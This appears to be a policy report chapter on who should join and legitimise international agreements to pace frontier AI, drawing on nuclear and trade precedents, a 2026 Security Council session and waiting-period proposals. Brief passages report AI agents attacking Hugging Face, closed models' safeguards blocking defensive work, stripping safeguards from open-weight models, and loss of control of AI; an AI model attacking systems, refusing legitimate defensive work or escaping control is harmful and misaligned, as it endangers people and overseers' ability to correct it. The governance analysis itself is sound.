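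Informal and treaty-based arrangements differ most clearly in the last column. A treaty can give inspectors a right of access, but the two intergovernmental AI bodies have no such right and depend on goodwill as much as the embedded evaluators do. National law could give evaluators the same right without a treaty. Anyone judging either kind of proposal should therefore look for the clause on what happens when a company or government refuses to hand over a document.

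## Decide who takes part and by what right

A right to demand documents applies only to the companies and governments that have accepted the agreement. Its designers therefore need to know who must join for restraint to work. They also need to explain what gives members the right to decide, because everyone outside the agreement will live with the results and may ask.

### The smallest group that could work

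A government or company has to take part if it could build the restricted systems, or give someone else the means to build them, while the agreement lasts. Few governments and companies meet this condition for limits on frontier AI.

| Who | What they control | What could happen if they stay out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading developers and the design of most advanced AI chips | The frontier keeps moving whatever others do |
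| China | Leading developers of open-weight models and a growing chip industry | The United States slows down and China overtakes it |
| Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Chip factories, memory chips and the machines that make chips | An outsider buys enough chips to catch up |
| Other countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Places to train models | Developers move their training runs there |

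An incident hotline needs only the first two. A long halt needs all of them, and the companies in each country have to obey.

Taiwan would be hard to include in a treaty. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China objects when Taiwan tries to join treaties as a state. Negotiators have worked around this before by admitting Taiwan to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". An informal arrangement could include Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, without settling Taiwan's legal status.

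#### When an outsider catches up

Suppose a developer outside the agreement is *g* months behind the members, counted in months of progress at full speed. The members advance at a fraction *s* of full speed and the outsider at a fraction *r*. If *r* is larger than *s*, the gap shrinks by *r* − *s* each month, and the outsider catches up after *g* / (*r* − *s*) months.

An outsider that is 12 months behind and works at full speed catches up in 12 months if the members halt, and in 24 if they slow to half speed. If a chip shortage limits the outsider to half speed, it takes 24 months to catch up when the members halt, and it never catches up when they also work at half speed. A pacing agreement can therefore work despite some outsiders that would make a halt fail.

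The outsider's speed depends partly on the members. Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' papers and products, so they may slow down when the leaders do. But investors and researchers who dislike the agreement may move to the outsider and speed it up.

The number of possible outsiders grows too. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 million in a year, $28 million in two years and under $5 million in three. Very few organisations can spend $1 billion on a model, but thousands can spend $5 million. Costs may fall more slowly for small developers because, as Davidson points out, many innovations mainly help large runs. Even so, a group that is big enough in the first year of a halt may be too small by the third, and its members will then have to persuade or coerce the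 newcomers.

#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make the problem harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can't take it back. An agreement among frontier companies can delay the first model with a dangerous capability, but if a member or an outsider then publishes such a model, inspecting large data centres will not stop it from spreading.

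A ban on publishing such models would also have drawbacks. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described one after OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July 2026. His team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model from China, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The incident shows that a ban would need to give defenders some other way to get capable models, though one case does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a defender.

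### What gives anyone the right to decide

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has *input legitimacy* when people accept it because they, or representatives they chose, took part in making it. It has *output legitimacy* when people accept it because it solves their problems. An independent central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy. The public doesn't vote on interest rates, but people tolerate this while prices stay stable.

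Output legitimacy is hard to earn by preventing disasters. If a pacing agreement works, its main result is a disaster that doesn't happen, while its costs, such as a medicine that arrives two years later, are easy to see. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The members of an AI agreement would also be claiming credit before there were any results to judge.

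Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more detailed test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought the consent of states too weak a standard, because many governments do not represent their people. They thought global democracy too strong a standard, because nobody knows how to bring it about. Their own test combines several standards:

- *Consent.* Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
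- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something that states could not get without it, and do so about as well as any feasible alternative.
- *Integrity.* Its conduct must broadly match its stated aims and procedures.
- *Transparency and accountability.* Outsiders must be able to find out what it does, and to challenge both its conduct and the terms on which it answers for that conduct.

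An institution can fall short on some of these criteria and still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets. The test does not require an institution to be fully just, which matters because no existing international body is.

### The Security Council session of September 2026

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI and international security. The heads of three AI companies took part, so governments could argue directly with people who had asked for restraint.

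Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three kinds of cooperation that Amodei proposed, none of which is a common limit on pace. Countries would first make narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also build systems to assess frontier models and verify commitments, and adopt common tests and a way to notify one another of serious incidents.

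In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, argued that a small group in a few countries is making decisions that affect everyone, and that everyone should make them. The companies had said that they were trapped in a race and would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and satisfy independent experts that a system is safe, both before training it and before releasing it.

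Delangue worried more about unequal access to AI than about its power. He spoke of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and the rest of the world.

The governments disagreed at least as much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

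Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, wanted humans to limit how fast AI advances, but warned that such pacing could become "gatekeeping" if a few countries set the speed while restrictions held the others back (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). That year, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate, up from five in 2022.

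The Security Council is a small group that can make rules for all countries. In 2004, after the discovery of a black market in nuclear technology, its fifteen members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. No other country had to ratify it. Several governments objected that the council had no authority to legislate for the world. A similar resolution on AI would be the fastest way to legally bind all states, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. Stimson Center researchers observed of a similar debate in 2025 that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

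The United States would probably use its veto. The day before the session, Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The talks with Xi in November did not change his public position. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

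Trump's objection has some basis in democratic theory. American voters can remove a president but not a UN official, and Buchanan and Keohane's first standard would count against a body that governed American companies after the United States had refused its consent. But the same reasoning works against the United States, because an accident with an American model could harm Pakistanis, who cannot remove an American president.

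### The case for a small group

Philosophers often argue that whoever can prevent a great harm with only a modest sacrifice has a duty to do it. Only a few companies and governments can slow frontier AI, so on this view the duty falls on them, whether or not anyone has authorised them. Bengio compared the world's situation to a car speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson inside. The driver of such a car should brake without waiting for the passengers to agree.

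While 190 governments negotiate, a few companies that nobody elected keep deciding how fast to build, so waiting for a broad agreement isn't neutral either. Until the negotiations end, the choice is between a small group holding back and the same group racing. A pause is also easier to undo than a catastrophe, so those who object to a pause can still be heard later.

These are good reasons for a country to slow its own AI development, but they don't give it the right to stop others. Six companies need little permission from abroad to slow their own training. If their governments also deny chips to everyone else so that nobody overtakes them, they are imposing a rule on others, and that takes a much stronger claim to authority. The catch-up calculation suggests that a long halt tends to lead to such restrictions, because the members must slow outsiders down to keep the halt worthwhile.

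The argument from urgency also weakens with time. A group that acts alone in the first month of an emergency may have no choice, but by the second year it has had time to consult the people its decisions affect.

### The case against a small group

People outside the group share the danger without having a say. Dar told the council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so "a handful of companies or capitals" could not decide how to manage them. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that poorer countries may be more exposed than rich ones, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their defences against hacking are weak and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan was responding to a June 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate regulation and share advanced chips among themselves. Ryan notes that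 the essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute.

Ryan also argues that a closed coalition would be less effective because it cannot inspect places it has no access to, so it knows least about the places it trusts least. This is true, but admitting every country would not by itself open Chinese data centres to inspection. Only an agreement with China could do that, and such an agreement might have just two members.

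#### Rules that suit the companies already in front

Karpf objects to letting company leaders set the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint, and it was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf notes that Amodei wants government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. As an alternative, he points to Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

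Like Karpf, Trump's adviser David Sacks sees a conflict of interest. Axios reports that he called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". But Sacks opposes new rules, whereas Karpf wants stronger public control of the industry. Sacks's charge would apply at least as well to the White House Accord, which he welcomed, because Mark Zuckerberg circulated its first draft.

A rule can benefit the company that wrote it and still be good. A better test is how it treats smaller competitors. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Exempting models far below the frontier removes most of the burden on smaller companies. The effect of limits on the pace of development is less clear. They restrict the leading company first, which puts it at a disadvantage,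 but they may also keep the companies in their current order.

Roytburg makes the same point about the Security Council proposals, arguing that a few rich companies could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, so limits on open ones would also remove some of their competition. Their commercial interest is a strong reason to let someone else draft the rules, though it doesn't show that their warnings are false.

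#### Safety as a reason to deny technology

Pakistan told the council that safety measures must not become instruments for denying technology. Roytburg reads this as a reference to American export controls on advanced chips, which Xi was asking Trump to loosen that week. The worry is reasonable, because the same controls can both support safety and deny technology. A chip shortage would help a pacing agreement last by slowing countries outside it, but it would also keep those countries' hospitals and businesses from running their own AI.

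Designers of export rules can partly separate safety from commercial advantage. A rule that caps a country's total supply of chips is hard to defend as a safety measure. It is easier to defend one that allows chips for running models, under inspection, and blocks only large unsupervised training clusters. If the members refuse chips even to a country that accepts every inspection, outsiders have good reason to think the members want a commercial advantage.

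### Treaties by the same standards

Treaties look better than informal agreements on consent, since each state decides whether to join, and outsiders can read what the members have promised. But consent means less when a state has no good alternative. The political scientist Richard Steinberg has described how the United States and the European Community ended the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization by leaving the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joining its replacement. Any country that turned down the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Many developing countries had opposed the package's rules on intellectual property, but they signed anyway. A country that needs American chips could face a similar choice over an AI treaty.

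A government's signature is also weak evidence of what its people want if they cannot vote it out. No pacing agreement can work without China, but since China is not a democracy, its consent adds no legitimacy under Buchanan and Keohane's first standard. Ghana's consent would add legitimacy because Ghana is a democracy, but it would hardly change the agreement's effect on frontier AI. Democracies also differ greatly in population, yet Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

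Consensus rules protect weak states from being outvoted, but they also let any state block the rest. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has sixty-five members and decides by consensus. Since 2009 Pakistan has prevented it from negotiating a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, arguing that a ban would lock in India's larger stockpile. Dar made the same complaint about frozen advantages in AI. The complaint may be fair, but when one state uses it to block an agreement, every other state has to live with the risk too.

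Governments can sometimes get around a veto. When India blocked consensus on the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But India was still free not to sign, and the treaty cannot enter into force without India's ratification.

### A club beside a treaty

Nuclear exports show how a small informal group and a nearly universal treaty can govern the same technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, about 185 countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five may keep theirs. In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agree to help one another obtain the equipment for it.

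Ryan holds the treaty up as a model because governments designed it for rivals as well as friends. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, but the other countries won stronger language on peaceful technology and a duty on the five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The superpowers would not have volunteered either change. Taking part got these countries better terms even though they had far less power.

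In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to meet privately in London and agreed on what they would sell and on what conditions. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has forty-eight members. It has no founding treaty, and its guidelines are not binding in international law; each government applies them through its own export controls.

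The group could act quickly because it needed agreement only from the countries that made the equipment. After inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of its secret programme from Western companies, the members agreed in 1992 to control equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. They also agreed to supply reactors or fuel to most countries only if those countries opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, a condition the treaty had never set so clearly for exporters.

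Many developing countries resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the start, complaining that a closed group was withholding technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. Their complaint grew stronger in 2008, when the group exempted India under heavy American pressure. India could now buy reactors without joining the treaty, while countries that had given up nuclear weapons still had to meet the full conditions. The exemption damaged the group's integrity, in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because the group no longer followed the rule it applied to others. India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016, but the group decides by consensus, and neither has got in.

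Export controls can also push an outsider to become a supplier. In 1978, again under American pressure, France cancelled a deal to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan had meanwhile obtained centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers' controls had made bombs slower and more expensive to build, and probably less common, but they did not bind a seller outside the group.

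A club of chip suppliers could run into the same kind of trouble. China is building its own supply chain partly because of American export controls, and once it can export advanced AI chips in quantity, a club that excludes China will control much less of the supply.

### Forums that let more countries in

China has been building a group for the countries that others leave out. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan was a founding member, and Dar praised the organization at the Security Council as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all".

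The organization offers many governments the access they most want. It has little to do with pacing AI development, and it includes only one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. It answers the charge of gatekeeping, but self-interest is still a motive, since China gains customers and influence when other countries build on Chinese open models.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. In 2025 the General Assembly decided to hold the first meeting in Geneva in 2026 and the second in New York in 2027, according to Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms*, which also quotes experts who called the UN's new AI bodies "a symbolic triumph". The Geneva meeting took place in July and let many countries take part in a standing discussion of AI for the first time. The Assembly had given it no power to adopt rules, so it put no limit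 on any developer. It was assigned to produce a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to inform later consultations among governments.

| Forum | Who takes part | The United States and China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Both in, each with a veto | Bind every UN member |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Both in | Agree non-binding standards by consensus |
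| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch | China only | Help members gain access to AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Both may attend | Discuss and summarise |

On membership alone, the G20 is the best compromise in the table. It includes both AI powers and most of the chip supply chain, and the African Union represents dozens of countries that have no seat of their own. Miliband's plan would still need American agreement, because the G20 works by consensus.

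Regional bodies already agree on more than their governments' speeches suggest. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The bodies chose different methods but similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. The African Union also insists on helping to draft global rules. Turbov concludes that the basis for cooperation exists without a grand bargain. That seems right for those subjects, but on most of them no country loses much by acting first. The analysis gives no sign that the same bodies agree on how fast frontier AI should advance.

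### What polls can and cannot authorise

Many Americans favour a slower pace. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

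Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If American companies slowed down because Americans are worried, they would also delay the results for people elsewhere who are looking forward to them. But cross-national surveys often use online panels, which in poorer countries reach mostly educated people in cities.

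Polls can be evidence that the public cares and that a senator can safely vote for restraint, but they cannot authorise a particular agreement. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast might want a treaty, stricter liability or a ban, and might change her mind on hearing the drawbacks. She has not chosen anyone to act for her and has no way to remove them if they act badly. Americans also cannot consent on behalf of Pakistanis. A majority in a poll gains authority only through a legislature or a referendum, where people know the terms and somebody is accountable for the result.

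### Whether informal diplomacy can include outsiders

An informal agreement does not have to be exclusive. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, used an expert survey and interviews to study how informal diplomacy could include more people, with Latin America as its main case. The experts trusted academics and civil society organisations most, but thought these groups had little power to shape outcomes. They ranked companies lowest, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency, even though companies have much of the technical knowledge that any agreement needs.

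Ebner and colleagues would therefore keep companies in the talks, but would prefer them to send engineers who build the models rather than policy staff, who are there to represent the company's position. They also want civil society organisations to help write standards and evaluate how well governance works. They think near-term cooperation is most feasible on incident reporting, a shared vocabulary of risks and training for governments with little expertise, because none of these requires a country to reveal sensitive details. They present informal diplomacy as a step towards binding rules, not a replacement for them. Their evidence is expert opinion, so it is a better guide to what diplomats might accept than to what would restrain a developer.

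The Basel Committee shows that an informal group can admit new members and consult outsiders. Until 2009 its members came from thirteen countries, nearly all of them rich, although more than a hundred countries had adopted its first accord. After the financial crisis discredited many of the largest members' regulators, the committee admitted China, India, Brazil and others, and it soon had members from twenty-seven jurisdictions. It also publishes draft standards for anyone to comment on. But large banks can pay for long technical replies, while depositors in small countries rarely reply at all, so most comments may still come from the industry.

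An AI group that wanted to do better could pay for independent experts to advise countries that have none, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected their proposals. Before restricting anyone else, it could also promise that any country accepting the same inspections will get the same access to chips. If the group kept that promise, Dar's charge of gatekeeping would be hard to sustain.

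## Combine the two forms and test a proposal

Governments created the Nuclear Suppliers Group to fill a gap that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had left. Governments working on AI could plan to use both forms from the start. They could write an informal understanding into a treaty later, agree on a broad treaty and add detailed protocols to it, or combine a small binding agreement with informal technical groups.

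### Three ways to combine them

Starting informally works best when the parties can practise at little risk. In 1989 two United Nations agencies introduced a voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals, under which exporters would respect an importing government's refusal of certain products. States turned the procedure into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 and kept the voluntary version running until the convention entered into force in 2004. By then some officials had used the procedure for over a decade, so the treaty changed the procedure's legal status more than it changed their daily work.

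A *framework treaty* states a common aim and sets up regular meetings, while separate *protocols* contain the detailed duties. Each state decides which protocols to ratify. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe and North America works this way. Its first protocol, in 1984, funded a shared network of measuring stations. The second, in 1985, required members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. An AI framework could follow the same order, with a first protocol on monitoring data centres and a later one on limits.

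The danger is that states join the framework and go no further. The US Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, within four months of its signing. The convention's first protocol, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, added binding emissions cuts but limited neither of the two largest emitters, though both had joined the framework. The United States never ratified the protocol, and it set no cut for China. An AI framework that also failed to limit the leading powers would be useless for pacing.

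A binding treaty suits duties that should stay fixed, while informal groups suit technical details that change every few months. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) draw on both the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of states that coordinates controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They propose that an expert panel revise the compute threshold whenever a new model matches older ones with less computing. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations performed as well as one that needed 10²⁵ a year earlier, the panel could lower the threshold by a factor of five. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a new law.

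An informal technical group can still fail to agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new export controls. Since 2022, several other members have adopted their own instead of waiting for the group.

### Nuclear testing from 1958 to 1963

The nuclear test ban is the best-known case of an informal understanding that came before a treaty. The moratorium that began in November 1958 rested on separate statements by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. That May, the Soviet Union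 shot down an American spy plane, which ended hopes of an early agreement.

Some people in both superpowers wanted to leave the testing moratorium. When Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department argued that it was delaying weapons development, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings about abandoning it. The moratorium favoured the Soviet Union, which had prepared to leave it. The Soviet Union left first, citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin, and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. The United States responded with an underground test within weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

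In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspections. Moscow had just begun a new series of tests and refused. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* counts a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962.

Those tests also spread radioactive fallout, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says public alarm about it forced governments back to negotiations. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to reduce tension. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the next to test in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments began talks on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later. They signed it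 on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The ten days are a little misleading. FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* puts the whole effort at eight years, and the United States and Britain had already presented a draft of the limited ban in Geneva in August 1962. When the politics changed eleven months later, the negotiators had a text to start from. Also, only three governments took part, whereas the Geneva committee had eighteen members.

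#### Why the treaty left out underground tests

An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. A small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver. The negotiators therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect for itself.

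Fallout dropped sharply as a result, but the arms race continued. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more than before. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A full test ban had no agreed text until 1996.

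A quick AI treaty would probably be limited in the same way. It could cap training runs at very large data centres, which governments can find from outside, but not algorithm research or small hidden clusters. It would still slow some dangerous projects, but it would also push developers towards work that governments can't detect.

### Do early promises help or hinder later law?

Supporters of early voluntary steps think they build trust, tools and habits that a later law can use. Amodei describes one way these steps can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Companies can copy each other this way without an agreement between competitors, so it carries little antitrust risk. But the evidence is Amodei's account of his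 own company, and a practice that attracts recruits is easier to copy than one that delays a product.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also favours starting before an international deal, but through domestic law. It argues that American rules could slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. It also says the US government could require companies to pace their work today with little setup, and that preparation would mainly make this cheaper and more effective.

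Critics reply that voluntary steps reduce the pressure for legislation. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told American voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. All three groups became less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This is worrying for anyone who sees the White House Accord as a step towards legislation, since most of the leading American developers signed it. However, the experiments measured attitudes to environmental rules, and a serious AI accident could quickly outweigh any such effect.

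The other complaint is that early steps entrench those who take part in them. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Whoever runs the first audits will probably shape the legal definition of an audit. A later law can correct this only if its drafters get advice from people who did not help write the voluntary version.

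The test ban gives the critics some support. The moratorium lasted almost three years without producing an agreed way to inspect underground tests, and the treaty that followed removed the fallout that had most alarmed the public. The chemicals procedure did better because officials built lists, contacts and working rules that the convention could adopt. A voluntary AI pledge is more likely to help if it also produces things that can be reused, such as a standard format for logs. It should also have an end date, so that the companies have to defend any decision to continue without a law.

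### Agreement after a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that a gradual sequence will lead to binding rules without a crisis. Their precedents include the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter Basel rules on bank capital, and the Chernobyl disaster. They do not claim that crises reliably produce good rules, and they cite the response to COVID-19 as one warning.

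The response to Chernobyl shows both the speed and the limits of moving from voluntary guidelines to a treaty. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By 26 September states had adopted a convention requiring governments to notify others of such accidents, and it entered into force a month later. States moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. But notification is the easiest kind of duty to accept, and states did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. That convention relies on peer review and does not make inspections compulsory.

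Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that agreement is difficult because the two powers are reluctant to accept limits and because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject and nearly failed once leaders noticed how much was at stake. A treaty that took several years would run into such changes repeatedly. Leicht therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry, in response to particular events.

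A window for agreement can open without a disaster. Leicht's opening example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States wanted because the race to build battleships had become too expensive or no longer served them. The navies then competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, much as the superpowers later moved their nuclear tests underground.

Waiting for a crisis is a poor way to prevent loss of control, because the first serious case may be one that nobody can reverse. Leicht and the Chatham House team both want governments to prepare short, modular texts beforehand, so that leaders meeting in a hurry can adopt one part without accepting the rest. Wilkinson and colleagues would add agreed red lines, methods for shutting down models and a formal crisis role for national AI safety institutes. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier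 AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which companies and agencies file their "if-then" plans in advance. They might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

### Building verification before the agreement

Inspection equipment takes longer to prepare than the text of an agreement. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter appeared with over 1,100 signatures and later passed 1,300. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The employees asked for the ability to slow down but left open when to use it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter,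 as saying that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, examined the letter's argument. It found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but weaker evidence about the risks and about pacing as a remedy. It still made 23 recommendations, choosing measures that would cost little or do some good even if the danger proved small. Several concern verification:

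- A consortium of government and industry would build prototypes and share hardware on which to test them.
- The consortium would coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing abroad without the other country's help.
- The United States would use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together.

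The verifiable data centre seems the most useful of these, because Chinese experts could inspect it and try to cheat its verification before either government had promised anything. IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. Those controls could make China less willing to cooperate on the rest.

The nuclear test ban offers a precedent for starting early. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to design a worldwide seismic network. The group tested it in 1984, 1991 and 1995, mostly when there were no serious talks on a full ban. The negotiators of the 1996 treaty therefore had a working prototype. AI researchers would have to do the equivalent in much less than twenty years.

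### One proposal in three forms

Amodei's November 2026 essay makes a proposal specific enough to test. After a developer trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

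Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will still use the new model for safety and security work during those days and calls the measure an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

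#### How much time a wait would buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, roughly estimates how much time a wait for each new generation of models would add. If six more generations separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, 14-day waits add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same arithmetic gives 360 days for 60-day waits, close to the extra year that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

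The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, a generous assumption. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a lag of about nine months.

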